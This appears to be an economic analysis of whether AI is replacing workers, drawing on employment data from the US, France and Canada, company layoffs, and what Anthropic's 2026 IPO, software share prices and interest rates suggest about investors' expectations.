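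The 19% gap would overstate the number of lost jobs even if AI had caused all of it. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a warehouse job instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI and rises in one that isn't. Both changes widen the gap, even though the graduate has a job. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but 19% is better treated as an upper estimate of its effect. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

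### France

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) examined hiring in more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, the comparison group, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). This gap of 20.8 percentage points is smaller for older workers.

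A 28% fall in hiring is much smaller than a 28% fall in employment. Suppose a firm with 100 young employees normally hires 20 a year to replace the 20 who leave. If only 15 leave next year, it can hire 25% fewer people and still have 100 employees. Something like this may have happened in France, because Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

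Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires of young people a year in France. That matters a great deal to people starting their careers, but it is only about one for every 400 of the country's roughly 30 million workers.

Similar employment growth at early AI adopters and other firms could still hide some replacement. The early adopters may be better managed or growing faster, and might have added staff more quickly without AI. The hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, so they don't show whether employers took on more young people temporarily instead.

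### Canada

Statistics Canada has found no broad effect of AI on employment. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) examined jobs that AI could affect heavily and where it seemed less likely to assist the worker. Employment generally grew in these jobs between November 2022 and December 2025, as it did in other jobs. A newer study from the agency found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in hiring young people, as MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported. Hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

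Mehdi and Frenette warn that they can't separate AI's effects from those of the recovery after the pandemic, rapid changes in Canada's population and trade disputes with the United States. These could hide job losses caused by AI, or cause losses that look like AI's effect. Broad age groups can also hide an effect. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* cites Statistics Canada figures for everyone aged 15 to 29, a group that includes many students with jobs in shops and restaurants, so a fall in hiring of graduate programmers would barely change the figures.

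Canada's results are hard to reconcile with large-scale replacement. According to Signal49, almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, but workers in those occupations have been no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. The Bank measured this change from 2019, so some of the increased difficulty finding work may predate ChatGPT.

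### What employers report

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. They therefore expected about half of the productivity gain to come from producing more and half from employing fewer people.

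This survey has no comparison group, so each executive has to judge what would have happened at the firm without AI. Many have little experience to draw on, and on average they used AI for only an hour and a half a week. The researchers also asked employees, who expected AI to *increase* employment by 0.5%.

Other surveys also disagree about the direction of AI's effect on employment. Genre and Parpais, economists at the Banque de France, analysed answers from about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that the firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. But in a survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services tended to expect faster employment growth. The two results are compatible if successful firms buy more AI and also take customers from their competitors, since those firms can expand while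 their industry employs fewer people.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company accounts could show replacement more directly if payroll fell as spending on AI rose. Few companies publish both figures, though Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has come closer than most. In November 2025 it said that its workforce had shrunk from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it had not replaced people who left, while average pay had risen from $126,000 to $203,000. Those figures imply that payroll fell by only 15%, from about $696 million to $590 million, while the workforce fell by 47%. Estimating the money available for AI from the number of jobs lost would therefore give far too high a figure.

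Klarna is also the best-known case of rehiring. In 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It began recruiting people for customer service again, but it kept using AI and its total workforce continued to shrink.

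Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The union said that calls were increasing and that managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologised the following month and let all the employees keep their jobs.

Reversals like these show that some employers overestimated what AI could do at the time. They are weaker evidence about today's models, and newspapers are more likely to cover an embarrassing reversal than a replacement that works. Salesforce, for example, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, though it moved some of the displaced staff to other jobs. Salesforce sells these agents, so it had a commercial reason to advertise the cut.

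Companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies that have other causes, according to DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry. It also concludes that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and information technology. When the payments company Block cut its staff from over 10,000 to under 6,000 in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. But Block had roughly tripled its workforce during the pandemic, so it might have made large cuts anyway.

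A fall in payroll alongside higher AI spending can also mislead at the hyperscalers, because they are spending so much on data centres that they have reason to save money elsewhere. They may cut staff to pay for chips even if AI can't do the work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's cuts of 14,000 office jobs in October 2025 were not really due to AI, at least not yet.

### Whether the effects are merely late

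People who expect mass replacement can reply, with some justification, that employers need time to catch up with the technology. Of the French firms already using generative AI, only 31% told Genre and Parpais (2026) that they had seen productivity gains, and 38% of all firms said a lack of uses was the main thing holding them back. The American payroll data end in June 2026, before the release of today's best models. Even a company that wanted to replace a department with the newest model would have had only a few months to try.

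The reply would be stronger if employment were responding faster as AI improved. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured took 32 months to reach 15% and another 11 months to reach 19%, so it widened by about 0.47 percentage points a month at first and 0.36 after that. Rounding makes these monthly figures imprecise, but they show no acceleration, even though the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold over much of the later period.

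If replacement were spreading, one would also expect it to affect experienced workers, increase dismissals and create a difference between firms that use AI heavily and those that don't. The American and French data don't clearly show any of these effects. The lag also can't explain why vacancies fell before ChatGPT appeared.

AI could still replace workers suddenly if it becomes able to do entire jobs. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in ability using more than 60,000 evaluations, in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI had mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few. Gradual progress makes an abrupt wave of replacement less likely, but it can still affect employment abruptly, because an employer may need a worker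 until AI can do every task in the job.

A lag of several years is therefore plausible, particularly for experienced workers. But this is still a prediction, and the small effects measured so far are equally consistent with AI mostly assisting people.

### What this means for the developers' revenue

The measured effects involve far less money than the valuations require. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations at the start. If AI caused the whole gap, and the same proportions apply to 160 million American workers, employers have about 1.9 million fewer young people in exposed jobs than they otherwise would. Assuming each would have earned $50,000 a year, employers save $96 billion a year in wages.

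The table compares this with larger effects, using the working assumption that developers receive a tenth of the value. For the executives' forecast, it combines 0.8% more world output with a saving of 0.7% of the world's labour income. Applying the forecast to the whole world is generous, because the survey covered only four rich countries.

| What AI does | Value created per year | Developers' tenth |
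|---|---|---|
| Causes the whole employment gap among young Americans | $96 billion | $10 billion |
| Replaces every young American in an exposed occupation | $456 billion | $46 billion |
| Has the effect executives expect within three years, worldwide | $1.37 trillion | $137 billion |
| Supports Peterson's optimistic requirement in year ten | $7.33 trillion | $733 billion |
| Supports Peterson's reference requirement in year ten | $27.9 trillion | $2.79 trillion |

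OpenAI and Anthropic have combined sales of about $118 billion a year, roughly twelve times what the employment gap could account for. Some of the difference may come from replacement that these studies miss, such as cancelled contracts with call centres abroad. But most of it probably comes from consumers, workers who do more with AI, and companies paying now in the hope of saving later. Developers' current sales evidently do not depend on replacement on the scale measured so far.

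Replacing paid work may not be necessary for the next few years of growth either. On Peterson's optimistic path, OpenAI and Anthropic need about $141 billion in the third year, close to what the executives' modest expectations would support if the two companies received nearly all of the developers' share. By year ten of that path, AI would have to create more than five times the value that the executives expect, and in the reference case about twenty times.

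Replacing mainly beginners could not fill that gap. Even if AI took over the work of every young American in an exposed occupation, developers would receive only about 6% of the optimistic requirement. AI would also have to replace or assist experienced workers, who earn more and are far more numerous, and whose employment has held up.

If larger-scale replacement comes later than expected, today's investors still lose. At a 15% discount rate, cash that arrives two years late is worth 24% less today, and revenue would have to be 32% higher to support the same price. At a 10% rate, the loss is 17%. Anthropic must also keep paying for the computing it has ordered, even if its customers have not yet reorganised their work.

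## What share prices show about investors' expectations

Anthropic's shares have been publicly traded since 19 November 2026, which gives a daily market price for a developer whose whole business is AI. The high price does not prove that investors expect AI to replace workers on a huge scale, because people can pay the same price for very different reasons. The share prices of software companies and employers, and the bond market, give some further clues about what investors expect.

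### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026).

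Anthropic's shares jumped on the first morning of trading but fell below the offer price within a week (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They had recovered by 2 December (Monasterio, 2026, *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*). Two days later they were 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). The company values in the table are based on roughly 18 billion shares, a count inferred from ABC News' first-day figures.

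| Date | Share price | Compared with offer price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | – | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | −9% | $1.36 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | $1.48 trillion |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | +35% | $2.01 trillion |
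| 4 December | about $120 | +45% | $2.17 trillion |

*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put the company's value $450 billion lower than ABC News did, although both used the same share price. They probably counted shares differently. FutureSearch distinguishes between existing shares and a "fully diluted" count, which adds shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees. The fully diluted count is better for judging how much Anthropic has to earn, because those future shareholders will also have a claim on the profits.

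Anthropic's market value rose by about $800 billion, or nearly 60%, from its low on 24 November to 4 December. Investors' estimates of how many workers AI will replace are unlikely to have risen by anything close to that much in ten days. The earlier fall was part of a wider sell-off in technology shares, in which Nvidia had its worst week since 2008. Anthropic had also sold only about 6% of its shares to the public, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers set the price used to value the whole company.

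Some of those buyers are index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they follow, so their purchases don't reflect a view about AI. BNN Bloomberg cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the end of November, during the recovery.

Even investors who studied Anthropic closely may not have considered where its revenue would come from. According to Euronext, they applied a multiple to the company's forecast revenue for 2028. The offer price valued the company at about eight times that forecast. Such a multiple usually comes from the prices of comparable companies, and it does not depend on whether Claude replaces accountants or helps them. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, calls this pricing a company rather than valuing it.

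### How an unlikely outcome can support the price

Suppose investors give Anthropic a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion and a 95% chance of being worth $0.8 trillion, with both figures in today's money. The average is

0.05 × $20 trillion + 0.95 × $0.8 trillion = $1.76 trillion

which is almost exactly what the company was worth at the end of its first day. The most likely result by far is that a buyer at that price loses more than half the money, yet the price is fair. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, calls this "small probabilities of infinity" in Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a published conversation with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein. Anthropic doesn't need a high chance of taking over everything, Furman says, to justify its valuation.

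A small change in the estimated chance of the better outcome has a large effect on the share price. Assuming the same two outcomes, the price on 24 November corresponds to a 3% chance of the better one and the price on 4 December to a 7% chance. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event to within a few percentage points, so large swings in the share price are unsurprising.

The better outcome in this example would almost certainly involve replacing labour. At a 10% discount rate and 2% growth, a mature company worth $20 trillion has to produce about $1.6 trillion in cash a year. If it kept 40% of its revenue as cash, it would need $4 trillion in revenue. If that revenue were a tenth of the value its models created, they would have to create $40 trillion of value a year, about two thirds of what the world's workers now earn. More than half of the $1.76 trillion comes from this outcome,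 so Anthropic's share price could depend on mass replacement even if nearly every shareholder thought it unlikely.

But other beliefs lead to the same price. A 30% chance that a company will be worth $5 trillion and a 70% chance that it will be worth $370 billion also average to $1.76 trillion. ABC News puts Apple at $5.1 trillion and Microsoft at $3.8 trillion, and neither got there by taking over a large part of the world's work.

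How much of the price ordinary success can justify depends on how likely that success is. To return 10% a year to investors without paying dividends, a company priced at $2 trillion has to be worth about $5.2 trillion in ten years. Ordinary success alone would therefore justify that price only if Anthropic were almost certain to become as valuable as Apple is now. If it has only an even chance of doing so, some of the price must reflect the possibility of a much larger success.

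### The fall in software shares

Early in 2026, investors sold shares in companies that they thought AI might harm. In late January Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, including one that reviewed contracts and handled other routine legal work. Monasterio cites a Bloomberg estimate that software, financial-services and asset-management companies lost about $285 billion in market value within days. That was about three quarters of the $380 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in February. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by as much as 18%, and shares in LegalZoom by nearly 20%.

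One explanation is that customers will use Claude instead of specialised software. Monasterio, who runs an AI company in the insurance industry, expects developers to enter nearly every category of software because they have to grow so quickly. In that case customers would pay one software seller instead of another, and their staff could all keep their jobs.

Another explanation depends directly on labour substitution. Many software companies charge per user, so they lose sales if their customers employ fewer people, even if those customers are happy with the software.

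Investors may also have overreacted. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called it illogical to think that AI would replace software, because AI agents use software tools. Asset managers' shares fell partly because some of their funds had lent heavily to software companies, a reason that has little to do with AI's ability to do office work.

The timing and the companies involved fit the first explanation best. Shares in legal businesses fell particularly sharply just after Anthropic released a legal product. If investors had mainly feared mass redundancies, the shares that fell most would probably have been those of companies that sell payroll and personnel software, whose income depends on how many people their customers employ. The sell-off is therefore good evidence that investors expected AI developers to take business from software companies, but much weaker evidence that they expected employers to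 cut staff.

### Citrini's scenario of mass job losses

Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, provided a more direct test on Sunday 22 February 2026, when it published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which it called a scenario, not a prediction. The paper is written as a report from June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have dismissed office workers and spent part of the savings on better AI, which lets them dismiss more. The unemployed spend less, and the companies that lose sales also cut staff to try to recover.

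When markets opened on Monday, the S&P 500 fell by about 1% and the Dow Jones by about 1.7%. American Express and the delivery company DoorDash, which both appear in the scenario, each fell by around 7%. IBM fell by about 13%, but Anthropic had announced the same day that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use. President Trump had also announced new tariffs over the weekend, so it is impossible to say how much of the wider fall Citrini caused.

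Even if the scenario caused all of the fall, few investors can have found it convincing. If investors had never considered it before, now gave it a 2.6% chance, and expected to lose 38% if it happened, the expected value of their shares would fall by about 1%. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. The firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and argued that the cost of computing would slow the replacement of workers.

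Citrini's scenario also makes mass replacement look much less attractive to shareholders than the market-size estimates do. In it, AI does the work, but most companies lose value because their customers have lost their incomes. An investor who owned the whole stock market would be worse off, even if AI developers' shares rose.

### How investors revalued employers

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, investors initially treated AI as good news for companies whose staff did work that it could affect. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of the work in each occupation a language model could affect, then used records of who works where to calculate how exposed each listed American company was. Over the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a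 day more than shares in the least exposed, or about 4 percentage points over ten trading days.

Two weeks of trading is a small sample, and many of the exposed companies were technology firms, whose shares could have risen for other reasons. Italy offers a useful check, because its data-protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that the more exposed Italian companies returned around 9% less than the less exposed ones during the ban. Both studies suggest that investors thought generative AI would make exposed employers more profitable, but they don't show whether investors expected lower wage bills or more output from the same staff.

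AI can lower both a company's costs and the prices it charges, so the later fall in software and legal shares is consistent with these results. A firm with $100 million in sales, $50 million in wages and $30 million in other costs makes a profit of $20 million. If AI cuts its wage bill by $20 million, profit doubles to $40 million. But if its rivals use the same AI and the firm has to lower its prices by 30%, sales fall to $70 million and profit to $10 million, half its original level, even though the firm has replaced the same amount of labour.

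The share prices of companies that buy AI are better evidence of who investors expect to keep the savings than of how many people they expect to lose their jobs. If investors expected mass replacement and thought employers would keep most of the benefit, shares in companies with large office payrolls should have risen strongly. The share price falls in early 2026 suggest that investors had become more worried about competition.

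### What interest rates show

Share prices partly depend on how a few companies will fare against their rivals. Interest rates offer a broader test, which the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed in 2023. They argued that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expected AI to bring very rapid growth, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should therefore already be high. A standard formula for this is

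r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 12% gives 13%. Chow and his co-authors pointed out that people who expected AI to kill everyone would also see little reason to save. Low rates are therefore evidence against both expectations.

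Long-term inflation-protected US government bonds yielded between 2% and 3% at the end of 2025. Interest rates rose in the autumn of 2026, according to Damodaran and BNN Bloomberg. Faster expected growth could have contributed, but so could inflation, government deficits and AI companies' borrowing, which Bernstein says has increased greatly since 2025. Companies were still borrowing to build data centres in November, which they could hardly have afforded at real rates above 10%. Bond investors evidently do not treat explosive growth as the likely outcome.

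News of better models has not clearly pushed interest rates up either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes. That reaction would be odd if each release brought mass automation closer, but there were so few releases that other news could have affected the average.

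Interest rates can be low even when investors see a small chance of explosive growth. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth about $74 at a real rate of 3%, and $29 at the 13% rate of the faster-growing economy. If investors give that economy a 5% chance, they will pay about $72 for the bond, a yield of 3.3%. The same 5% chance that more than doubles Anthropic's value in the earlier example therefore adds only 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate. Shareholders who bet on an unlikely transformation and bondholders who ignore it can both be pricing their investments sensibly.

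The test also concerns growth rather than jobs. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more, and if AI moves income to wealthy owners, they will save much of it. Both kinds of saving would push interest rates down. Fornaro and Wolf's model includes a version of this, in which weak consumption can require rates below zero. Low real rates are good evidence that investors don't expect everyone to be much richer soon, but they don't rule out an economy in which AI replaces many workers and most of the gains go to a few people.

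### Baker's choice between AI profits and everyone else's

In *Tech CEOs Say AI Is Ushering in an Age of Abundance*, Wilkins cites Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, an American think tank. Baker argues that current valuations make sense only if, within about five years, either AI companies earn enormous profits or the profits of all other American companies collapse. He considers both very unlikely.

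Baker has done a similar calculation for Nvidia. He finds that if its investors want a return of 15% or 20% a year, the company would need 25% or 30% of all corporate earnings in 2036. He uses such high returns because he thinks investors should demand them when the success they are betting on is possible but unlikely. This is a good reply to Furman, because a small probability can justify a high price only if the profits in the successful case are very large, and somebody has to pay them. The $1.6 trillion a year in the earlier example is about 40% of the roughly $4 trillion that all American corporations now earn before tax.

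AI developers' profits can come out of wages as well as other companies' profits. In Peterson's reference case, OpenAI and Anthropic together generate $697 billion in free cash flow in year ten. That is about 17% of current American corporate profits, but less than 5% of the $15 trillion that American employers pay in wages and benefits. If total pay fell by $697 billion and the money went to the two developers, every other company could still earn what it earns now.

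In practice, much more would have to come out of wages, because customers pay for the developers' computing and other costs as well as their profits. The two companies' combined revenue in the reference case is $2.79 trillion, or almost a fifth of American pay. Employers would also want to keep part of the saving. If developers captured a tenth of it, employers and their customers would gain nine dollars for every dollar that went to a developer. Other companies' profits would then rise, the opposite of Baker's second case, at least until competition forced them to cut prices.

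Taking money from wages is therefore a way the first possibility could happen, rather than a third possibility. Baker's argument shows that AI profits on this scale would be extraordinary, but not that they are impossible. His case against them depends on two further beliefs. When The Real News Network asked him about jobs, he compared AI to the internet, which put many small retailers out of business without causing mass unemployment. If AI's effect is similar, the profits will not come from wages.

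Baker also argues, in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), that open-weight models from China can do most of what customers want, and that AI will be too cheap to earn OpenAI and Anthropic trillions of dollars. The first claim fits the rapid fall in prices, but he goes too far when he writes that "almost no one has any use" for the most advanced models. Closed models still received 86% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August, even though switching there is easy.

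Baker's second case could also arise if the money came from wages. Workers spend most of what they earn, so if their pay fell by $2.79 trillion and the people who received the money saved half of it, other companies could lose well over a trillion dollars in sales. Their profits might then fall sharply, even though none of the AI developers' income had come directly from those profits. The outcome would depend on investment and on how governments and central banks responded.

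Baker also has evidence that American consumers already spend more than their pay would normally support. Wages and benefits equalled 75 to 76% of consumption between 2013 and the pandemic, but had fallen below 72% by the second half of 2025. He estimates the extra spending at about $1 trillion a year, or 3% of output, and attributes it largely to the rise in share prices. The ratio falls whenever spending grows faster than pay, even if pay is rising, so Wilkins's headline is wrong to present these figures as evidence that AI is pushing down wages.

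### The case that AI shares are a bubble

If investors are overpaying, the share price does not show what the developers need to do. The argument that AI must replace labour because the valuations require it would then fail, since the valuations may turn out to be wrong.

Bernstein describes the AI boom as "probably a bubble", mainly because of the gap between what companies are spending and any plausible estimate of what they will earn. He has sold his own shares in SpaceX. Furman adds that nothing seems to keep customers with one developer, since a person who complains to Claude about the bill can get instructions for switching to ChatGPT. He also thinks most people do not need the newest model.

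Krugman compares AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s, when the technology was important but the companies that spent the most on it captured little of the gain. Zitron (2026) notes in *AI Had Better Work Out* that the Nasdaq 100 fell 77% from its peak after that boom. Krugman (2026) reports in *After the Bubble Bursts* that in early November 2026 hyperscalers' shares were 27% below their peak and the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had risen sharply.

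Private investors have become more cautious about OpenAI too. Forlini, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both its target valuation and the amount it sought. When news broke on 4 December that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, CoreWeave, which rents computing to AI companies, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, though its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Anthropic's shares hardly moved. Investors more likely thought OpenAI was losing customers to its rivals than that businesses wanted less AI than expected, because weaker demand should have lowered Anthropic's shares as well.

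Some people who make the bubble case still believe AI can replace labour. In *When the music stops* (2026), the venture investor Mikael Johnsson criticises how suppliers such as Nvidia invest in their own customers, and expects many AI valuations to collapse. He also thinks automating professional services is an even bigger opportunity than replacing older business software, in a market at least ten times the size of cloud software. An investor can consistently believe that AI will take over a great deal of work and that today's shares are a bad way to profit from it.

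There are good reasons to be cautious about calling a bubble. Furman decided that Tesla was a bubble in April 2017, when it became more valuable than Ford or General Motors while making far fewer cars. Its shares have since risen by about 2,000%, so even a severe crash would not make his call profitable. He keeps his savings in a global share fund that includes the AI companies. Krugman, who leans towards the bubble view but is unsure, sees little of the popular excitement he remembers from the 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sport. Established companies with large profits are doing most of the spending this time, although they now borrow for some of it.

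Anthropic's first weeks of trading are weak evidence of whether investors expect its growth to depend on replacing labour. Terrats (2026) points out in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that 11 of the 15 largest American offerings since 2006 were below their offer price after a year. A weak first year would therefore be normal for an offering of this size, whatever happened to AI or to jobs. Terrats, who runs a company that builds its products on Claude, still expects Anthropic to do well.

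If AI shares crashed, employment could fall without AI having replaced anyone. After the 1990s technology boom collapsed, the United States took four years to regain the jobs it had lost, according to Baker. A similar slump would cut jobs in technology and finance, where exposure to AI is high, and researchers could easily mistake those losses for the replacement of workers by AI that investors had hoped for.
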